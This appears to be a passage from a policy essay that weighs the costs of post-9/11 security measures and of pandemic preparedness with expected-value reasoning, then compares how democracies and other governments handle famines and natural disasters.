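Defenders of the response can point out that nothing like 11 September has happened again. The worst jihadist attack in the United States since then killed 49 people at a Florida nightclub in 2016. According to the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman in Georgetown University's *25 years after September 11, terrorism scholars reflect* (2026), only one plot directed from abroad has succeeded in the country, a 2019 shooting at a naval air station that killed three people.

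Low danger and good protection would explain this record about equally well. At the break-even rate of 0.75 attacks a year, security that removed 95% of the risk would still leave about one attack every 27 years, and the chance of having none in 25 years would be about 39%. The quiet years therefore don't show whether the money was well spent.

Failed plots are better evidence. If terrorists had been active enough to justify the spending, the authorities should have stopped about 18 plots on the scale of the 2001 attacks by now. Byman names one, al-Qaeda's 2006 plan to bomb seven transatlantic flights. Most of the plots that Mueller and Stewart reviewed were small, and the two doubt that officials were hiding large ones. Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* asked agencies to describe secret successes, even in general terms, and received nothing. Would-be attackers who gave up early would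 not appear in any record, but shopping centres and crowded streets remained easy targets, so a determined terrorist had little reason to give up.

Officials in 2001 had none of this evidence. RAND's *Five Myths about 9/11* (2011) defends them, arguing that nobody knew how many more attacks were coming and no administration could have waited to find out. Intelligence agencies thought as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives might be in the country. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later said that he and every security expert had expected dozens of similar attacks over several years. Anyone who believed that would have expected far more than 0.75 attacks a year, so the early spending was not an overreaction by the expected-value test.

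That defence became weaker each year. By 2005, the FBI reported that it had found no true al-Qaeda sleeper cells in the United States. A government updating its beliefs would have started cutting back the least useful measures around then, but the extra spending was still $75 billion a year when Mueller and Stewart measured it.

### Byman's account of success and error

In *Misunderstanding 9/11*, Byman (2026) calls the American counterterrorism record impressive. Al-Qaeda's central organisation has not carried out an attack in the United States or Europe for over a decade, and terrorists have not obtained nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Byman still thinks officials and many analysts made five mistakes, which he sets out more fully in his chapter for Clarke and Broekaert. He worked on the staff of the 9/11 Commission and admits that he shared some of these mistakes.

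1. They saw the attacks as a sign of worse to come, when they were exceptional. Later attacks in Madrid, London and Paris killed far fewer people.
2. They warned about the terrorists' strengths without allowing for how much damage counterterrorism was doing. Security services around the world began sharing intelligence, and drones killed leaders or drove them into hiding. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, complained that "the entire world became a CIA office".
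3. They expected any lawless region to be as dangerous as Afghanistan had been. The Taliban controlled about 90% of that country, so al-Qaeda could train thousands of recruits in safety. The civil war in Iraq, by contrast, produced no attacks on the United States or Europe.
4. They treated jihadists as one movement. Many groups had only local aims, and supporters of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State later fought each other.
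5. They overestimated America's ability to remake other societies.

Expecting worse attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney said that the government should respond to a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear bomb as if it were "a certainty". A 1% chance of a $5 trillion loss is an expected loss of $50 billion, which justifies a very large effort. Cheney's policy was a form of probability neglect, because treating the loss as certain makes the effort a hundred times too large.

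Byman's point that counterterrorism succeeded counts against part of Mueller and Stewart's case, because it means that attacks were rare partly due to the effort to stop them. But he mainly credits intelligence sharing, policing and strikes on leaders, and in the Georgetown interview he says that many of the security measures adopted after 2001 were, in hindsight, unnecessary. He also acknowledges using hindsight to list the mistakes, so not all of them count as overreactions. Officials in 2001 could hardly have known that the attacks were exceptional, but they had more reason to doubt that they could quickly build a stable democracy in Iraq.

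### The wars and the roads

The wars cost far more than security at home. In 2009 they cost about $150 billion, twice the yearly increase in domestic security spending. Brown University has estimated that the whole "war on terror" cost $8 trillion and killed 900,000 people over 20 years. In Iraq, 4,506 American service members and hundreds of thousands of Iraqi civilians died.

RAND argues that the invasion of Iraq was not strictly an overreaction to the attacks, because the Bush administration made a strategic choice to remove a hostile government. *The curse of the Black Swan* (Mueller and Stewart, 2016) agrees that the attacks did not require the war, and says that its supporters used them as an opportunity to pursue a plan they already had. Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict this. As a measure against terrorism, the war would fail the expected-value test even if it had cost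 nothing, because it increased the harm. Byman traces the Islamic State to the insurgencies that followed the invasion.

The case for going into Afghanistan was stronger, since al-Qaeda's training camps were there. Mueller and Stewart think pressure through Pakistan and Saudi Arabia might have persuaded the Taliban to hand over al-Qaeda's members, but nobody can test that now. Destroying the camps did not require a twenty-year attempt to rebuild the country, which ended with the Taliban back in power.

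If another large attack would set off another such war, preventing it would be worth much more. In their 2011 article, Mueller and Stewart estimate that the domestic spending would then break even at roughly one attack every 30 years, about the same rate as for the nuclear bomb in New York. They would prefer that the government find ways to keep itself from starting the war.

The response also seems to have caused deaths on American roads. Some travellers switched from flying to driving, which is much riskier. The same article cites an estimate of 2,300 extra road deaths by the end of 2003, caused by fear of flying and the inconvenience of airport screening. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated about 1,500 in the first twelve months. Other researchers have attributed some of the increase to stress, because fatal crashes rose in the Northeast, near the attacks.

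These estimates differ because researchers have to compare the actual number of deaths with a forecast of how many there would otherwise have been. About 42,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads at the time, so 2,300 extra deaths would be little more than 2% of the total. A slightly different forecast could therefore double the estimate of extra deaths or remove most of it.

A separate estimate attributes 500 or more road deaths a year to people driving short distances because airport queues have made flying slower. Mueller and Stewart value these deaths at $3.2 billion a year. They should count against security policy because it created the queues, whereas the fear of flying came from the attacks and faded. If the estimate is right, the queues cause about as many deaths every six years as the attacks did. However, it comes from a single study, and the effect may have shrunk as passengers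 got used to screening.

### Why the measures have outlasted the fear

In 2002, nine in ten Americans considered international terrorism a critical threat. When Gallup asked people in February 2026 to name the country's most important problem, terrorism was not among the main answers Byman reports. The questions differ, so the fall in concern is smaller than it looks, but Americans clearly worry less about terrorism than they did. The Department of Homeland Security, the airport checks and most of the legal powers introduced after the attacks are still in place. Abigail Hall writes in Reason that her children will think of body scanners as a normal part of flying.

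Congress had tried to prevent this with sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to another. Congress set a new expiry date for these and then kept postponing it until 2015.

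In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using the business-records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When the two provisions expired on 1 June 2015, Congress restored them the next day but banned that kind of bulk collection. They expired again in March 2020 and Congress never renewed them, although investigators could still use them in cases that had already begun. The sunset clauses gave critics a chance to change the law, but the law changed little until Snowden's leak showed what the government was doing.

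Section 702 has followed a similar path. In 2024 Congress renewed it until 20 April 2026, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026), and Common Dreams (2026) reported a further extension of ten days. The law lapsed on 12 June, for the first time since 2008. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) says "the sky has not yet fallen", but the lapse is a weak test of whether the law is needed, because court certifications allow the surveillance to continue until March 2027. According to Tuccille's *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (2026), the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, called the terrorism threat "the highest it's ever been" and blamed Democrats in Congress for the lapse.

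Mullin's remark shows what legislators risk when they let a security measure end. The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, observed that a politician who asks for more security can never be proven wrong, and one who asks for less can never be proven right. If repealing a measure raises the chance of an attack during the next few years from 1% to 1.1%, and an attack happens, there is only a one-in-eleven chance that the repeal caused it, but the people who voted for repeal will probably get the blame. If no attack happens, supporters of the measure can say that only the government's other efforts prevented one.

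Politicians may exaggerate this danger. When a bomb killed 241 American troops in Lebanon in 1983, President Reagan withdrew the rest and easily won re-election the next year. The bombing of an Air India flight in 1985 killed 280 Canadians, about the same share of Canada's population as the United States lost in 2001. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, and Mueller and Stewart report no lasting political consequences. But these governments only had to avoid starting a large response, not dismantle a department with 272,000 staff and explain to voters why it was no longer necessary. Restraint also did not stop al-Qaeda, which bombed two American embassies in 1998 and a warship in 2000 before the attacks of 2001.

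Expertise has proved easier to lose than agencies or legal powers. Hoffman says that many experienced analysts and investigators have left federal service since early 2025, and that the country's counterterrorism structure is "fraying". In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security also cancelled $18.5 million in grants for preventing terrorism, a tiny sum compared with its budget, and researchers in the field regretted the decision. The Washington Institute's *9/11 Led to an Explosion of Counterterrorism Expertise. Are We Squandering It?* warns that knowledge that took decades to build could disappear much faster. Byman wants steady funding because "expertise, unlike troops, cannot be surged" when threats change suddenly.

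## Pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19

American security budgets stayed high after the fear of terrorism had faded, but money for preventing pandemics has been much less steady. Jim Kim, then president of the World Bank, said in 2015 that the usual response to pandemics was "panic, neglect, panic, neglect". The remark appears in *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), a report by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, an expert panel set up at the World Bank after the West African Ebola epidemic. The official death toll from COVID-19 had passed 7 million by March 2024, so the pandemic is a good test of whether a large enough disaster can end the cycle.

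### Twenty years of emergency money

SARS, a new coronavirus, infected 8,098 people in 2003, killed 774 of them and cost the world economy about $40 billion. Health workers contained it within months, and the US Congress spent very little on it. Two years later, a bird flu called H5N1 was spreading out of Asia. It killed more than half the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. The scare led President Bush to ask for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic before one began. He made the request two months after Hurricane Katrina had shown how badly a failed emergency response can damage a president politically. Most of the money went on vaccines, antiviral drugs and other supplies.

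| Outbreak | Emergency money from Congress | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | $16 million | Interest faded once the disease was contained |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2005–06 | $6.1 billion | Stockpiles and vaccine factories, then falling budgets |
| H1N1 flu, 2009 | $7.7 billion | Masks used and mostly not replaced |
| Ebola, 2014 | $5.4 billion | About $500 million moved to Zika in 2016 |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.1 billion | Approved seven months after the request |
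| COVID-19, 2020–21 | $4.6 trillion | Mostly relief for households and businesses |

The Ebola money also helped fund the office that later ran the main American pandemic exercise, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*.

Before COVID-19 these sums came to about $20 billion over 13 years, or roughly $1.5 billion a year. Much of that paid for treating patients and stopping outbreaks already under way. Meanwhile the regular budgets shrank. Federal grants to help states and cities prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, and a similar programme for hospitals lost almost half its money. Health departments can use emergency grants to buy equipment, but they can't easily hire laboratory scientists with them because the money runs out in two years.

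The 2009 flu pandemic, by contrast, made it harder to justify requests for pandemic money in 2011, because the earlier spending seemed to have been wasted. The virus reached 208 countries within the year but turned out to be milder than governments had feared. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used about 6 million. Critics accused governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) of exaggerating the danger. But governments had to order vaccine before they knew how deadly the virus was, so the unused doses don't prove that they overreacted. In 2010, an official British review found that the government's £1.2 billion response had been proportionate.

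### The masks that nobody replaced

An N95 respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters out at least 95% of airborne particles. The US government bought tens of millions of masks with its bird flu funding and kept them in the Strategic National Stockpile, a federal store of medicines and equipment. In 2009 the stockpile sent about 85 million N95s to the states.

Congress cut spending across the government over the next few years, and the stockpile's yearly budget fell from roughly $600 million in 2010 to under $500 million in 2013. The stockpile's managers gave priority to drugs for threats such as anthrax and smallpox because those drugs had no other buyers, while hospitals could get masks from any supplier. That was a reasonable way to use a small budget in normal times, but in a pandemic hospitals around the world need masks at the same time.

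Manufacturers had learned from the 2009 outbreak that emergency demand for masks might not last. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas mask maker, bought machines and hired about 150 workers during the outbreak, then nearly went bankrupt when hospitals returned to cheaper imports. The government later paid another company to design a machine that could make 1.5 million N95s a day, but did not build it after receiving the plans in 2018.

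In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s and another 5 million past their expiry date. The health department estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion in a year of severe pandemic, or 9.6 million a day. At that rate, the usable masks would have lasted little more than a day, and the 85 million that nobody replaced would have lasted another nine days.

Replacing those masks would have cost only about $64 million if each cost 75 cents. Storing the full 3.5 billion would have cost $2.6 billion. Since respirators last about five years, that is $525 million a year, roughly the stockpile's whole budget. It would probably still have been worth it. If there is a 2% chance of a severe pandemic each year, the masks break even if they avert $26 billion of harm when one comes. In October 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of COVID-19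 to the United States at $16 trillion, including lost lives and health. The masks would have had to reduce that by about a sixth of 1%. A factory that could start quickly might have supplied the masks for much less.

Replacing the 85 million missing masks would not have solved the problem, because billions were needed. Their absence has become a well-known example of neglect, but the larger failure was that nobody had arranged a way to get that many.

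### The pandemic that never came

The 1976 swine flu vaccination program also gave officials an example of what can happen to people who prepare too eagerly. Early that year, a new swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Some scientists thought it resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed about 675,000 Americans. David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. In March President Ford announced that the government would try, and Congress provided $135 million. When insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, Congress made the federal government liable for injuries instead.

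Clinics began vaccinating on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. By then the virus had not appeared anywhere else, and the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness notes that it had disappeared within a few weeks of the outbreak. Doctors started to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, and later studies found about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the campaign in December.

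The decision to make the vaccine was sound by the expected-value test. If officials in March saw a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 Americans, and expected vaccination to save half of them, then spending $135 million would save an expected 1,000 lives, at $135,000 each.

Giving people the vaccine in October is harder to defend. The southern hemisphere's winter had passed with no sign of the virus, which was strong evidence that it was not spreading. If the chance of a pandemic had fallen to 0.1%, vaccination would have saved an expected 50 lives. Vaccinating all 215 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 extra cases of Guillain-Barré, which kills at least one patient in twenty, so about 100 people would have died. Officials did not know about that side effect, but they knew that any new vaccine might have one. The government could have stored the doses and waited.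 The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the next administration, criticised officials for treating the production and use of the vaccine as a single decision.

The political damage is easy to exaggerate. Ford lost the November election, but most of the bad news came afterwards, and voters had other reasons to reject him. Sencer did lose his job within months, while it is hard to name anyone who lost a job in the 2010s for not replacing the masks.

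### What governments knew by 2019

The working group's 2017 report gathered estimates of what pandemics cost in an average year. The US National Academy of Medicine put lost income at $60 billion, and the economists Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers put it at $80 billion. Including the value of the lives lost raised the total to $490 billion. The Academy thought $4.5 billion a year would be enough to prepare the world. Even if pandemics cost only $60 billion a year, that spending would pay for itself if it reduced losses by 7.5%. The working group calculated that many countries could be better prepared for less than $1 per person per year, but only if they already had a reasonably good health system.

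In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel that WHO and the World Bank had set up the year before, gave a much blunter warning. Its report, *A World at Risk*, described a "very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. Only a third of countries had the capacities that international health rules required. The G7 countries had promised at four meetings to help 76 countries build them, but had not checked whether they were keeping that promise. The board set governments a list of targets to meet by September 2020.

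Exercises had shown similar weaknesses in two of the richest countries. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a flu pandemic, according to the UK government's *Annex A* (2020). The government's *Annex B* records the organisers' conclusion that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The government did not publish this conclusion until October 2020.

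The British government did so little about Cygnus partly because of Brexit. In 2018 and 2019, officials put Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal, ahead of carrying out the Cygnus recommendations, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. Oliver Dowden, a former deputy prime minister, told the public inquiry into COVID-19 that Yellowhammer had left the country "match fit", because the government had hired about 15,000 extra staff and built up stocks of medicines. He may be partly right. A no-deal Brexit was also far more likely in 2019 than a pandemic, so moving staff was not obviously a mistake. But the inquiry heard that officials had set aside other work for at least 32 emergencies since 2009, and if more urgent work always comes first, preparations for a rare event never get finished.

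The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, came closer to what happened. 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals spent four days in August 2019 responding to an imaginary flu from China that was expected to make 110 million Americans ill. The US health department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists the problems the exercise exposed.

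- The health department was supposed to lead the response but had no way to give tasks to other departments.
- It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and supplies, and would have to ask Congress for it.
- The country could not make enough vaccines, syringes or N95 masks, and other countries would be trying to buy them too.
- States did not know how to request supplies, and closed their schools at different times.

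According to HuffPost, citing the *New York Times*, the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons. It did not have long to act, because the department finished the document in January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. Congress approved its first emergency money, $8.3 billion, about six weeks after that case. Until then, the department's main reserve for outbreaks had $105 million, around 1% of what the exercise had shown it would need.

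Yet the findings were hardly new. Officials and experts had warned for decades that poor planning would hamper a response, according to the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). Agencies had also written a range of joint plans for biological emergencies, according to *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. But they had very little money they could use without asking Congress.

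### What preparedness would have cost

In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. The World Bank had expected a flu as bad as the 1918 one to cost $3 trillion, so COVID-19 did several times the economic damage forecast for a deadlier disease. Part of the gap exists because the IMF counted five years of losses. But the earlier forecasts also seem to have underestimated how long people would stay at home and governments would keep businesses closed.

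If a pandemic like COVID-19 comes once a century, the expected loss of output is $138 billion a year. The estimated cost of preparing has also risen. In 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to spend $31.1 billion a year, seven times the Academy's figure. That spending would pay for itself only if it prevented about 23% of the expected losses. Counting the value of lives saved would greatly reduce that share, but on output alone the case for spending is less overwhelming than the usual comparison between a few billion for prevention and trillions in losses suggests.

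The case is stronger for the United States. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65.3 billion on vaccines, tests and disease monitoring over seven to ten years. If a pandemic costing $16 trillion happens once a century, the average loss is $160 billion a year. Over ten years, the programme would have cost about $6.5 billion a year, so it would have broken even by preventing about 4% of that loss. Congress did not fund it, or a larger request the following year. The six COVID-19 relief laws cost $4.6 trillion. GAO later estimated that fraud in their unemployment benefits alone cost between $100 billion and $135 billion, more than the proposed cost of the whole programme.

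### Planning for the wrong disease

How much the extra money would have prevented depends on what governments would have bought with it. Britain had prepared more than most countries, but its public inquiry concluded that it had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) found that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, dealt only with flu and gave little thought to stopping a disease from spreading. Ministers virtually abandoned the strategy as soon as COVID-19 arrived.

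The British government had good reason to expect flu, which had caused all four of the previous century's pandemics that spread quickly around the world, while health workers had contained SARS. Its mistake was to assume that an outbreak of anything else would stay small. In its 2017 risk register, the government allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic flu, but no more than about 100 from any other new infectious disease. COVID-19 has killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

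Some measures would have helped against either disease. The most important was a system that could expand quickly to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* confirms that Britain did not have one. Officials had been told about this. Testing, tracing, hospital capacity and border controls came up repeatedly in exercises between 2003 and 2016, including one about MERS, another coronavirus. Hallett partly blames staff turnover. New officials did not know what earlier exercises had shown, and the documents were hard to find. Departments also tended to write more guidance instead of fixing the problem.

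Hallett wrote with hindsight, like the students in the drawbridge experiment who judged a precaution after the flood. She describes the cost of the pandemic as proof that spending on preparedness is vital, but one pandemic cannot prove that, because the value of the spending also depends on how often pandemics occur and how much it would have helped. Her evidence on repeated findings is more convincing because officials had it before 2020. She also recommends that the government tell Parliament at least every three years which risks it has decided to accept, with the costs and benefits. These reports would at least record what officials knew when they decided.

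### Whether prepared countries did better

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries out of 100 on how well they could prevent and handle outbreaks. The United States came first overall and Britain second, with Britain scoring highest for responding quickly. The table shows how some of these countries did in the pandemic.

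| Country | Rank in 2019 | Score | Reported COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | About 250 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | About 220 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 75.6 | About 120 |
| Australia | 4 | 75.5 | About 9 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | About 11 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | About 1 |

Several early studies found that countries with higher preparedness scores had reported more deaths. High-scoring countries are mostly rich, so they have more old people and count deaths more carefully, both of which can raise reported deaths even if preparedness helps. Suppose a well-prepared country lets the virus infect 10% of its people, and 1% of those infected die. It has 100 deaths per 100,000 people and records them all. A younger, poorly prepared country lets the virus infect 50%, of whom 0.3% die. It has 150 deaths per 100,000, but if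 it records only a third of them, it reports 50, half as many as the well-prepared country.

In 2023 a group of researchers that included some of the index's creators corrected for both problems by using excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) and adjusting for age. Countries with higher scores then had lower death rates. However, the index's creators had an interest in finding this, and rich countries have other advantages that could help explain the result. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found no clear link between preparedness scores and infections. Trust in government, and especially trust in other people, predicted infections better.

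The creators also replied that the index measured what a country could do, which its leaders might still fail to do. Even in 2019 the United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare. In Britain, the inquiry's second report cited modelling in which locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. The statistics regulator has since written to the inquiry about how it presented that figure, which depends on assumptions about how people would otherwise have behaved. Still, a few days plausibly mattered a great deal, and better laboratories or larger stockpiles could not have made ministers decide sooner.

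The index also gave countries credit for not restricting travel during outbreaks, even though closing the border was probably the most effective thing Australia and New Zealand did. The index is therefore poor evidence that preparedness fails and only fair evidence that it works. Preparing for specific tasks, such as tracing contacts, seems more likely to help than a high average score across the index's 140 questions.

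### What COVID-19 left behind

The pandemic led to a treaty that is still incomplete. According to WHO, its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which is legally binding on countries that join it, on 20 May 2025. They left the hardest part for an annex. Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies developed from them. No country can formally join the agreement until members adopt the annex.

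They were supposed to do so in May 2026. The target is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In September negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and which pathogens the annex would cover. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for an advocacy group, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush. One of the agreement's original architects disagreed and urged countries not to lose momentum, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador said negotiators had made considerable progress on both halves of the bargain, News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*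 (2026) reports.

The Chernobyl conventions took five months, but they mostly committed governments to contact each other about nuclear accidents. Under the annex, countries with drug companies would be asked to give up part of their vaccine supply when their own voters want it most.

Funding has fallen further behind than the law. In 2022 governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries prepare. It awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, or about $440 million a year. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that these countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from abroad. *The Pandemic Fund 2026 2nd Quarter Newsletter* (Pkhakadze, 2026) shows that the fund was still paying for work in Ghana in 2026. But health aid from individual governments is shrinking sharply, and *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid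 Recedes* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that experts expect development bank loans to replace it. A finance minister is less likely to borrow for disease monitoring, which also protects other countries, than to accept a grant for it. Donors did make several large pledges to global health in September, according to *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly* (Cullinan, 2026).

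The United States has retreated furthest from pandemic preparedness. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, citing the organisation's handling of COVID-19, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. In 2025 his administration cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that had protected most Americans from COVID-19, and proposed ending the federal grants for hospital preparedness. It also left the White House pandemic office, which Congress had created in 2022, with almost no staff.

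This is partly backlash rather than forgetting. Many Americans came out of the pandemic angrier about closed schools and vaccine rules than about mask shortages. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws limiting what health officials could order in an emergency. Some of those officials had overreached, and limits may be reasonable, but the worst pandemic in a century left parts of the country with fewer powers to fight the next one. By contrast, after the attacks of 11 September, which killed far fewer Americans, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which still has a budget of tens of billions of dollars.

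Other governments have kept more of what they built. The European Union set up a new authority for health emergencies in 2021. The UK government ran a large national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025 and tracks its promises to the COVID-19 inquiry on a public dashboard. Countries also agreed to stronger international health regulations in 2024, although the United States rejected them. Scientists now know much more about making vaccines quickly, and budget cuts can't erase all of that knowledge.

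Even so, COVID-19 has produced much less lasting prevention than the harm it caused would justify. Leaders meeting at the United Nations in September 2026 renewed their commitment to preventing pandemics, according to WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026). The draft they had negotiated that summer, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), described the world as "still insufficiently prepared".

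The American mask stockpile did recover, and by January 2022 it held more than 750 million N95s, over 60 times as many as two years earlier. The government gave 400 million of them to the public. Respirators bought in 2021 are now reaching the end of their five-year life, and the government will have to decide whether to replace them.

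## Whether democracies do worse, and cases of action in time

Almost all the neglect described so far happened in democracies, where officials face voters every few years. That does not show that elections caused it, because inquiries and newspapers in democracies publish evidence of neglect, while other governments can often hide it. Finding out whether democracy is at fault requires comparing democracies with other kinds of government facing similar dangers.

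### Elections, newspapers and famine

The best-known comparison favours democracy. *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999) argues that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine. Famines mostly kill poor people who cannot afford food, so a government can save them by offering paid work. This is easy if the government makes a serious effort, and Sen thinks elections, opposition parties and newspapers force it to make one. India, Zimbabwe and Botswana all got through severe droughts this way in the 1970s and 1980s. In China, no newspaper or opposition party could attack the government's disastrous policies, which stayed in place for three years while nearly 30 million people died between 1958 and 1961.

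Critics have looked for exceptions to Sen's argument. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, objects that it rests partly on assumptions about what motivates people, and tests it on the Indian state of Bihar. Harvests failed there in 1966, but the state declared a famine only in April 1967, after an election brought in a new government. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, found that people starved in Malawi despite a free press, competing parties and a government that paid close attention to food. Rubin mainly blames a breakdown in relations with the foreign donors on whom Malawi's weak government depended.

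Whether these cases refute Sen depends on what counts as "substantial", and both were far smaller than China's famine. Both are consistent with the weaker claim that elections and a free press make mass starvation much less likely. But it is hard to tell how much of India's record is due to elections and a free press, because independence, food aid and better harvests also helped to end famine there.

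Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, partly avoided this problem by comparing 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. All were democracies, but they differed in how many people read newspapers and voted. They measured how much more food a state government distributed when harvests fell, and how much more it spent on relief when floods damaged crops. They included state and year effects, much like the county and year effects in Healy and Malhotra's study.

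A 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in food distribution in a state with typical newspaper circulation, and a 2.28% rise in a state at the 75th percentile for circulation. States with higher turnout also responded more, while a state's income made no detectable difference to how much food it distributed.

Newspaper readers may differ from other people in ways that also affect governments, such as being better educated. But only newspapers in regional languages had an effect, not those in English or Hindi. Education alone would probably not produce that difference. Local coverage could, because regional papers are the most likely to report a local flood and to reach the people it has hurt.

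But Besley and Burgess measured relief, not prevention. They also found that state governments distributed about 15% more food in election years and the years just before them, which fits the American evidence that voters reward help they can see. Elections and newspapers seem to be good at getting governments to help once people are visibly suffering.

They work less well on suffering that never becomes news. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze made this point themselves in 1989. In the mid-1980s, about 12 in every 1,000 Indians died each year, compared with 7 in every 1,000 Chinese. At China's rate, India's population of 781 million would have had about 3.9 million fewer deaths a year. Every eight years, poor nutrition and healthcare therefore killed more Indians than the famine had killed Chinese, and no Indian government fell because of it.

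### Disaster deaths under different governments

Preparing for an earthquake is a harder test for democracy than feeding people in a drought, because officials have to act before anyone suffers. In 2005 the economist Matthew Kahn compared deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Richer countries had as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Democracies also had fewer deaths, although that result was only borderline statistically significant.

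Earthquakes allow a fairer comparison than most disasters, since instruments measure their strength separately from the damage they do. *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention* (Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper 2011) reports that countries where earthquakes are common have fewer deaths than others, presumably because they enforce better building standards. Poor countries adapt less. More people die in corrupt countries and in autocracies whose ruling parties are weakly organised. An earlier working paper with the same title, covering 1960 to 2005, reports that young democracies also do poorly.

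These results do not divide neatly between democracies and autocracies, because a well-organised one-party state may protect people better than a new democracy does. Cuba, for example, moved almost two million people to safety before Hurricane Ivan in 2004, and the storm killed nobody there.

*Earthquake Mortality and Damage*, an essay by Plümper and Neumayer (2011), explains why the frequency of earthquakes matters so much. Where earthquakes are common, a government that neglects building codes takes a political risk, and democracies respond more strongly to that risk because they answer to more people. Voters consider the same codes a nuisance where earthquakes are rare. Plümper and Neumayer therefore expect an earthquake in Spain to kill many more people than an equally strong one in Japan. If they are right, democracy's advantage depends on voters knowing about the danger, and it should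 be smallest for disasters that no living voter has seen.

*Gimme Shelter* (Ahlbom and Povitkina, 2016), a working paper that became a 2017 journal article by Persson and Povitkina, tries to separate democracy from the quality of a country's institutions. It covers 125 countries and measures how many people the average natural disaster affected, meaning those who needed urgent help such as food or shelter. Democracy and institutional quality are each scored from 0 to 10. The institutional score combines corruption, law and order, and the competence of the civil service.

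Before adjusting for other differences between countries, each extra point on the democracy score is associated with about 36% fewer people affected by disasters. (The paper's figure of 56.5% is the increase for each point lost.) Adjusting for institutional quality, wealth, population and disaster frequency shrinks the difference to about 13%, which is not clearly distinguishable from zero. Much of democracy's apparent advantage may therefore exist because democracies tend to be richer and better run.

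The effect also seems to depend on the quality of institutions. In the final model, one extra point of democracy multiplies the number of affected people by *e* to the power of (0.471 − 0.106 × *quality*), which gives the following estimates.

| Quality of institutions | Country at about this level | Effect of one more point of democracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bangladesh | 17% more people affected |
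| 5.35 | Turkey | 9% fewer |
| 6 | Poland | 15% fewer |
| 8 | | 31% fewer |

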